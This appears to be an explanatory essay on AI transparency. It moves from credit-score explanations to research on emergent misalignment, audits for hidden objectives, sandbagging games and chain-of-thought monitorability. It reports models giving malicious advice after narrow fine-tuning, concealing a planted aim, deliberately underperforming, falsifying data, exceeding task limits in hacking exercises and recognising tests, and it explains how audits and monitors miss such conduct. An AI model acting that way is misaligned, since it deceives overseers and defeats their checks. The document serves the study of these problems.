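| | Ms Huber's points | Average of all applicants | Attribution | Average in her city | Attribution |
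|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21 | 20 | +1 | 26 | −5 |
| Years at address | 10 | 20 | −10 | 8 | +2 |
| Late payments | −4 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 27 | 38 | −11 | 33 | −6 |

If the company compares Ms Huber with all applicants, her main problem is that she moved fairly recently, and her income counts slightly in her favour. Yet according to the counterfactual, her income was €300 too low. Both statements are true, because more income would have made up for the points she lacked elsewhere. If the company instead compares her with applicants from her own city, who earn more and move more often, the attributions change. Her income becomes the main problem, and her years at the address help her.

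The two methods also give different results when facts interact. Suppose another company deducts six points from people who are both under 25 and new to their address, and compares them with an older, settled applicant to explain the deduction. SHAP adds the two facts in each possible order and averages the effects. The first fact added changes nothing and the second lowers the score by six points, so each receives an attribution of −3. But changing either fact alone would restore all six points, so a counterfactual explanation attributes the whole deduction to each. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that, in real models, popular attribution methods often differed on which features mattered most, and that the practitioners they surveyed had no principled way to choose between them.

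A company that can choose among true explanations has a reason to choose the least embarrassing one. If being a man would also have earned an applicant three more points, the company would rather tell her about the €300. A single counterfactual therefore seems a poor way to meet the CJEU's requirement that people understand which of their data the company used, even though the court suggested that such information could be clear enough. A regulator could ask companies to list every type of data they use and to give a counterfactual for each type that could have reversed the decision. Ms Huber would then receive three sentences instead of one, which is still concise.

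### Whether people are owed reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases a moral right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to pursue and speak up for their interests within the institutions that make decisions about them. To do so, they need to know the rules in advance, so they can plan, and the reasons for a decision afterwards, so they can contest mistakes or unfair treatment. Ms Huber can use the counterfactual about income to plan. If she wants to contest the decision, she may gain more from learning that the company counts years at an address, since she can argue that moving house is weak evidence of whether someone pays a phone bill.

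One objection to explaining credit scores is that people who know the rules will exploit them. If applicants learn that a long stay at one address earns points, some will stay registered at their parents' home, and the score will become less accurate. This is a good reason to keep some fraud checks secret, but a weaker reason to keep credit scoring secret in general. Someone who raises their score by earning €300 more is also better able to pay, and a factor that applicants can easily fake was a risky basis for a decision even before the company disclosed it.

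Alex John London disputes that explanation should come first, at least in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories that seemed to explain why a treatment should work have often been wrong. London would therefore rather rely on careful tests of a system's accuracy and reliability, and he warns that insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate system.

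This is persuasive where good tests exist, but even in medicine a readable model can reveal a problem that a measure of accuracy misses. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction matched the hospital records because doctors had treated the patients with asthma more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. A trial of the model in use could also have exposed the problem, but possibly only after patients were harmed.

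London's argument is much weaker for credit. A phone company that refuses Ms Huber never finds out whether she would have paid, so it has far less evidence about the accuracy of its refusals than about that of its approvals. A patient and her doctor also want the same thing, whereas a lender may profit from a rule that is accurate on average but wrong about Ms Huber. The lender can hardly expect her to accept its overall accuracy in place of a reason.

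In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that an algorithm should have to give the same kind of reasons as a person, and no more. A literal reading of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's "transparent to inspection" would create a double standard by requiring more of the algorithm. This objection has less force against the CJEU, which rejected the full formula as an explanation and asked for principles that CK can understand, like those a loan officer might give.

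The CJEU requires the reasons to describe what the company actually did, which is stricter than everyday practice with people. A loan officer may sincerely give a reason that played no part in her decision, and usually no one can prove it. With software, a regulator can check the reason by changing one fact and running the score again, as in the mortgage audits. The stricter standard is justified because it is much easier to meet with software. It could still backfire if lenders avoided it by returning to human officers, whose reasons are harder to check.

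## Emergent misalignment: a narrow change with effects nobody foresaw

A regulator can check the reasons for a credit score by rerunning the model, but only if the model hasn't changed. Developers often change a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. A company that fine-tunes a language model on its own contracts expects it to get better at contracts and otherwise change little. In February 2025, researchers reported an experiment in which a similar expectation was badly wrong.

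### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. The answers consisted only of code, with no comment to warn the user.

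The model learned to write insecure code and did so for more than 80% of new requests, which the original GPT-4o rarely did. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with human values. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted those that scored below 30 as misaligned.

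The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. It suggested hiring a hitman when a user was fed up with their husband, advised a bored user to look for expired medicines, and said that AI should enslave humans. The rate rose to about 50% when the researchers used the newer GPT-4.1.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* calls this effect emergent misalignment. In machine learning, "emergent" describes something that appears in large models and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from small ones. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed almost none of the effect, so a company that tried the insecure-code data on the cheaper model first would have been reassured. The paper's supplement states that, as far as its authors know, no one had predicted this type of behaviour.

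### What the control conditions rule out

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code in nearly the same way. These models did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect.

Another possibility was that the training had weakened the model's safeguards. To test this, the researchers used models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models helped users who asked for something dangerous, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

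The most informative condition kept the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for security flaws, for example to use in teaching. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues infer that the intention the examples seem to reveal matters. An assistant that supplies flawed code for a class is helping the user, which isn't true of one that slips it to someone unsuspecting.

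The effect also appeared in a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, so the effect doesn't depend on the safety training that companies add later. Training data without code can cause it too. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue almost 15,000 sequences of numbers, and then removed the instruction from the data. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training data. The insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them inside Python code, and some models that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions gave misaligned answers in this format.

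### A character the model had already learned

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. It first showed that training on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

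The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features behind the change. They picked out 1,000 of its 2.1 million features that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning. They added each of these to the activations of the original model to see whether its answers became misaligned, and narrowed the list to ten. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text when a morally questionable character is speaking. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

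Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed with it.

One suggested explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its initial training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning then strengthens whatever makes the new examples more likely. If those examples contain hidden security flaws, fine-tuning would strengthen a malicious character, which would also express hostile opinions about humanity and give harmful advice about husbands.

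A simplified calculation shows why the teaching condition would make such a difference. Suppose a malicious character would slip a flaw into half of its answers to innocent requests, and a well-meaning one into 5%. The malicious character is then ten times as likely to give a flawed answer. Even if the odds start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of the well-meaning character, six flawed answers shift them to 100 to 1 in favour of the malicious one. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds don't change. A neural network does not carry out this calculation, but training that rewards the likelier explanation would push it in the same direction.

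Two further results fit this account. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer it tries. A score contains far less information than a written example, yet rewarding incorrect answers was enough to produce broad misalignment, as if the training only had to select something the model already contained. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

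The effect was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject may therefore stop the misbehaviour from spreading without removing the original tendency to write insecure code.

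### Replications and limits

Several publications from 2026 support the persona account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the relevant part of a model's internal representation before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it more plausible that the persona is a cause of the misalignment and not just a description of it.

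*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles the teaching condition but involves no fine-tuning. The researchers put eight examples of harmful advice into a model's prompt, using the same wording either as an assistant's answers for the model to continue or as documents for it to read. With harmful financial advice, 32.4% of the model's scored answers to other questions were misaligned when the examples were assistant answers, and 0.7% when they were documents. With advice on extreme sports, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%.

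*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment is less stable than the first results implied, and highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. OpenAI's experiment used different data, so its quick reversal may be genuine, but developers should not rely on 120 examples as a standard fix.

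Nearly all the harmful training data came from language models. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The usual measure, the overall rate of misalignment, is also crude. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with similar rates can differ markedly in which of eight behaviours changed, and that a low rate can hide a large shift in one of them. A company that checks only the overall rate could miss a change in the behaviour that matters most to its customers.

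### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Developers forecast a language model's average error, or loss, using scaling laws, which are smooth curves. The simplest is L = aC<sup>−b</sup>, where L is the loss, C is the computing power and a and b are constants estimated from smaller models. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. A company can estimate how much a larger model will lower the loss before paying to train it.

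Specific abilities have been much harder to forecast. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. One task is such a small part of what a model learns that performance on it can change abruptly while the average hardly moves.

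Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a three-digit answer to a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 20% to 43% and then to 93%, its accuracy on whole answers rises from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%. Someone who had measured accuracy on each digit would have foreseen the improvement.

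This helps only if people know which ability to measure. Anyone testing GPT-3 could have thought of arithmetic, but before 2025 nobody had a reason to check whether training a model on more insecure code made it mention hitmen more often. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suspects that the concepts researchers use to describe language models are holding back their science, and that better ones would match what happens during training. Emergent misalignment is a good example, because "insecure code" describes the training data accurately but is a poor description of what the model learned from it.

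### Forecasting traits

Researchers now try to forecast traits such as deceptiveness as well as abilities. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before harmful fine-tuning. They could partly predict from these activations how aligned the model's answers would be afterwards, so some of the variation in alignment between questions has its source in the model before fine-tuning.

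The toxic persona feature may also provide an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. The models became mildly misaligned in tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the feature became substantially more active at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. Its activity also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in others, which suggests that the feature can help detect problems it was not chosen to detect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, could produce it at will and compared the model before and after a short training run.

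The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics to forecast how behaviours change during reinforcement learning, using two measurements taken beforehand: how common a behaviour is, and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The behaviour's log-odds are L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that show it. In the simplest equation of this type, each training step changes L by c × g, where g is the behaviour's advantage in reward and c is a constant reflecting how fast the model learns.

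Suppose a model flatters users in 1% of its answers, so L, the log-odds of flattery, is about −4.6. If flattery earns slightly more reward and L changes by c × g = 0.05 per step, then after 100 steps L is about 0.4 and the model flatters users 60% of the time. If flattery earns slightly less and c × g is −0.05, the share falls to about 0.007%. Before training, auditors would find 1% in both cases.

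The researchers estimated the constant from a single training run and used it to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, which leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The method also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. But someone has to name and measure the misbehaviour first, so the method would not have helped anyone who had not thought to look for emergent misalignment.

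A theory of training might eventually remove this limitation. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause instead of training against the symptom. An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about how to earn reward instead of just doing the task. Developers can use a hypothesis like this to anticipate a trait before anyone has measured it. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that the organisation has made testing current models its second priority, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models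 will do".

The field is still far from such a theory. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 ways of training simple agents on one or more tasks in sequence. They write that researchers still lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new surroundings.

Even a known effect can vary unpredictably in size. OpenAI found evidence that training a model to be honest and open to correction in realistic conversations can improve its behaviour more broadly, the reverse of emergent misalignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

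### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a customer-service model on 6,000 sample conversations written by another language model, and a third of them contain bad financial advice. A customer mentions that her child has swallowed a cleaning product, and the model recommends a dangerous home remedy. In 2024, the bank would have been at fault for the bad financial advice, but hardly for failing to foresee the medical advice. Today it would have a much weaker excuse, because researchers have repeatedly shown that training a model on bad advice about one subject can make it harmful on others.

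The bank still can't predict this particular answer to this particular customer, but people now know about this kind of failure. An effect is unforeseen if nobody expected it, but unforeseeable only if nobody could reasonably have been expected to foresee it. The bank's staff may be just as surprised as they would have been in 2024, but their surprise no longer shows that the harm was unforeseeable.

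Courts have long drawn a similar line for physical accidents. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy was playing with a lamp when it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion but still held the workers' employer liable, since burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. Feinberg's account of fault likewise requires only that the harm be of the kind that the conduct made likely.

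Whether a harm counts as foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly people define its kind. Everyone knows that language models sometimes do unexpected things. If the kind were that broad, every harm would be foreseeable, and the only way to avoid fault would be to use no models. If the kind were "dangerous advice about cleaning products after fine-tuning on financial advice", hardly any harm would be foreseeable. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether the known kind is specific enough to suggest a precaution, which "models can be surprising" is not. If the bank knows that fine-tuning on bad answers can cause harmful answers on other subjects, it has reason to check its training data and to test the finished model on questions unrelated to banking.

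These precautions take little effort, since the original experiment needed only eight questions. Responsibility also depends on who can be expected to know about them. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can follow the research, and should warn its customers about the effect. A small clinic that uses the service would have a fair excuse if nobody had warned it, but not if it had ignored a warning.

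### What developers can promise

Developers cannot honestly promise that fine-tuning will change only the behaviour it targets, but they can use tests to estimate the maximum rate of a behaviour they test for. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 1,000 independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3% (1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup>). A service with a million conversations a day could produce almost 3,000 misaligned answers in that time and still be consistent with that result.

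The calculation also assumes that users ask the same sort of questions as the testers. Users of a language model try questions and formats that no tester tried, whereas Deep Blue played the same game in testing as against Kasparov. Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word, so a thousand tests without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

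A more credible promise would cover what the developer does as well as how the model behaves. The developer could promise to publish which subjects and formats its tests covered, repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning, and withdraw a model whose answers turn harmful. Customers could check whether the developer had kept such a promise even after an unforeseen failure. To keep it, the developer would also need a way for users to report strange answers, because the first sign of a new kind of failure may come from a customer who asked about an unrelated subject.

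## Finding a hidden aim in a model: the 2025 auditing experiment

Tests of a model's answers can miss a harmful tendency that appears only under conditions no tester tried. A developer could give stronger assurances about a model's behavior if it knew what the model was trying to do, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought the makers of a general system would have to verify. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how well people can uncover a model's aim. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they trained a language model to pursue a particular aim and conceal it, then asked four teams of researchers who did not know the aim to look for it.

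### Planting the aim

The aim came from a common training method. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model can raise its score by exploiting those mistakes. Researchers think this is one reason chatbots flatter their users.

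Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model from one of Meta's open Llama models, using the same three stages of training, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Marks and colleagues had first trained the original model on invented documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to answers that recommend a film or urge the user to vote. They then trained it to exploit these mistakes. Finally, they tried to make it confess and trained it to keep the secret.

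One test conversation with the rebuilt model shows how little an auditor might notice. In an answer about photosynthesis, the model put the efficiency of plants at 3.5%, added that this is odds of roughly 1 to 28, recommended two documentaries and urged the reader to stay informed. When asked about the odds, the model explained before the final stage of training that reward models favour this sort of thing, but after that stage it answered that odds are simply a helpful way to express probabilities.

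"Aim" here means that a single goal explains what the model does, even in situations it never practised. It does not imply that the model has desires. To test this, the researchers left five of the mistakes out of the second stage, so the model had been trained on descriptions of them but never rewarded for exploiting them. The rebuilt model exploited them anyway, which would be surprising if it had learned only a list of separate habits.

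### How the teams found it

Three of the four teams found the aim. These three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference. If exactly one team had failed for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) provides better evidence, because AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the aim in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning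 were key to finding the aim. In one run, an agent used the interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model's reply included a recommendation to pack bottled water.

Searching the training data works because it can connect a strange habit to its source. An auditor who has noticed the bottled water can search the training documents for it and may find an invented article that attributes it to reward models. The auditor can then easily find the other mistakes and the aim that unites them.

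A sparse autoencoder can reveal a similar connection inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues used one on their rebuilt model and examined the 20 features most active where the assistant's answer begins. One of these, feature 30277, is active when the model puts a country's population in brackets, writes a number with needless decimals, recommends a film or tells the user to vote. These habits have nothing obvious in common, but the same feature is also active when the model reads the invented documents about reward models. This suggests that the model had linked the habits to one another and to the documents.

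In the original Llama model, the feature is active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so it isn't specific to the aim. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. In the original experiment, the auditors had an autoencoder trained on the invented documents, which probably made relevant features easier to find.

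Auditors can sometimes find clues to a model's hidden aim without looking inside it, by having it write something other than the assistant's replies. A language model can write any part of a conversation, but this one was trained to keep its aim secret only in the assistant's part. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the reward model's mistakes. When they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. If samples are independent, 20 of these third-person samples have about a 91% chance of including at least one clue (1 − 0.886<sup>20</sup>). But both methods almost always failed on the rebuilt model, so auditors can't rely on them.

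### Tools that help and tools that distract

An experiment with one model cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation.

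When the agent could only chat with the model, its guesses included the right behaviour 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied text fragments for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or alter activations helped less, and autoencoders made little difference overall. Altering the activations to make a model more honest reduced the agent's success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent wasted time investigating.

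Autoencoders did help with one model, whose responses were sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about policy. But with each of three other tools, the agent succeeded 14 or 15 times.

How the models had learned their behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent did best, succeeding 51.3% of the time, on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had received the weaker form of training in secrecy. It did worst, at 22.2%, on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger form. The training method may explain why interpretability seemed so much more useful in the 2025 experiment. A model trained on descriptions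 of its own behaviour is likely to have features for those descriptions, and the activation tools in *AuditBench* helped most with models of this kind.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee success either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The auditors could examine activations, but classified only one model correctly. When they were also allowed to train the models, they got two right, fewer than one would expect from guessing. At first they accused all three honest models, in which the opposing team had planted harmless quirks to mislead them. Commercial models also have many quirks, and an auditor who treats each one as evidence of a hidden aim will accuse nearly every model.

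### Aims that nobody planted

In all these experiments, someone knew the right answer and could tell the auditors whether they had found it. Nobody can do that for a commercial model, which may have no hidden aim at all. An aim that developed by accident might also be harder to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, whereas an aim that emerged over long training might be more diffuse. Searching the training data would probably help less too, because the data are unlikely to include a document describing an aim that nobody intended.

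Finding one aim also does not show that there are no others. Auditors could use a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake to estimate how much they have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 problems in a model, a second team working separately finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems, which implies a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain.

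This estimate will be too low if some problems, such as a well-concealed aim, are hard for everybody to find, because both teams will tend to miss them. The method is therefore better at showing that an audit is unfinished than that it is complete.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Interpretability requires specialists and access to the model's activations. A model's chain of thought is much easier to inspect because it is mostly in ordinary language and another model can read it automatically. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why it can be informative. On hard tasks, models have to write their reasoning down because their design limits how many steps they can carry out before producing the next word. The text serves as working memory for longer reasoning. On easier tasks, models don't need to write their reasoning down but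 often do anyway. For example, models that cheated on a task have first written things like "Let's hack".

A model's chain of thought can still leave out what determined its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. It did in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model.

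These figures don't show that a chain of thought hides three quarters of everything a model does. Korbak and colleagues note that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write down from what it tends to write down. A model can follow a hint without writing any reasoning, so the experiment measures what it tends to write down. The results are weaker evidence about long, complicated plans, parts of which the model would have to put into words.

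Korbak and colleagues also warn that developers could lose this source of evidence through training. Developers usually reward reasoning models for correct final answers and do not grade the reasoning itself. If they began to penalise reasoning that looks bad, a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. Even without such penalties, extensive training on final answers could make the reasoning drift away from readable English. New designs could also let models reason at length in their activations without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure monitorability, the degree to which a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. If it falls during training, a developer could release an earlier version of the model.

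### The decline of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) disclosed a substantial fall in monitorability. A system card is a developer's published report of its tests on a model. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The score multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour that the reader detects by the share of cases without it that the reader correctly clears. Shares of 80% and 90%, for example, give a score of 0.72. A reader that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none.

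Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths, mainly because it wrote shorter, less informative chains of thought and more often wrote almost nothing. It could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Astra thus had less need to write its reasoning down and less tendency to do so, which weakened both of Korbak and colleagues' reasons for expecting informative reasoning.

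When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most, but not all, of the difference disappeared. In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a justification that appeared independent of the opinion. Chen and colleagues had found the same failure in much older models. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone who read only the answers would have been better informed with Astra.

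The decline extends beyond OpenAI. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although Argon's reasoning remained readable and informative. Anthropic has expressed similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers some hope that developers can reverse the decline by training for monitorability directly. This training worked whether or not a model's monitorability had fallen. The effect of training on the chain of thought depends heavily on what developers reward, so the result need not contradict the warning against such training. Rewarding reasoning that looks harmless encourages a model to leave things out, but developers can instead encourage it to include them by rewarding reasoning that helps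 a reader predict its behaviour. It is not yet clear how well the improvement survives further training.

### Inspection before a release

In 2025, Anthropic began auditing models for hidden aims and similar problems before release, starting with Claude Opus 4. It later tested whether its audits would catch a model that was working against the company. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditor using an automated agent's results classified all five correctly within two hours.

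The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Some of its roughly 2,100 transcripts showed the other two committing obvious sabotage and even stating their intent, but the summary left these examples out, and they were too few to raise the average scores noticeably. The human auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This test was easier than the one Marks and colleagues set, because none of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing.

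Anthropic delayed internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for a real inspection. According to the model's system card, the company was worried enough about the model's capabilities to hold a 24-hour review, for the first time, before making an early version widely available to its staff. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24, 2026. Anthropic later limited the release to a small number of partners because the model could find and exploit security flaws, not because the review had found a bad aim.

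Interpretability contributed evidence that behaviour alone could not. One early version of Mythos Preview shut down several jobs when a user had asked it to end only one, which could have been a mistake. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's tools also found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in early versions. Such features make an innocent explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because a feature's label is an interpretation. Anthropic also admitted that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to overestimate how reliably it could monitor the model's reasoning.

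OpenAI released Astra despite the fall in monitorability, citing tests in which Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. Outside testers got some similar results. In a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, good behaviour in a test is convincing only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The testers knew that Astra often recognised the tests only because they could read its chain of thought. If a future model recognised a test without writing anything about it, testers would have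 no reason to doubt its good behaviour. The decline in monitorability therefore also weakens the tests that OpenAI used to justify the release.

A readable chain of thought can help explain a model's behaviour, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra show. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the limits of its task. In runs that the testers had selected as likely to produce this behaviour, Astra always considered those limits in its reasoning and still often exceeded them, so ignorance of the limits is a poor explanation. But Astra also often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the exercise was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this had affected its actions.

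OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

Inspection can also leave a developer too confident. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Earlier inspections had supported a more confident judgement, which Anthropic revised after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

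### What a loan applicant can use

These methods mainly make a model transparent to its developer. Suppose Ms Okafor's bank rents a language model to assess loan applications. The developer can examine the model's weights, training data and full chain of thought. The bank sees much less, and Ms Okafor receives only a letter. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that several Claude models omit the reasoning by default.

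Ms Okafor might not learn the true reason for the decision even if the bank sent her the full chain of thought. Suppose the model is biased against her neighbourhood, and its reasoning reveals this in 25% of the decisions that the bias affects. A developer that reads 20 of these decisions has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one that reveals the bias (1 − 0.75<sup>20</sup>), assuming they are independent. Ms Okafor can read only her own decision, and if the bias affected it, there is a 75% chance that the reasoning doesn't reveal this. Chains of thought can therefore help a developer detect a bias in the model without reliably showing an applicant whether it affected her case.

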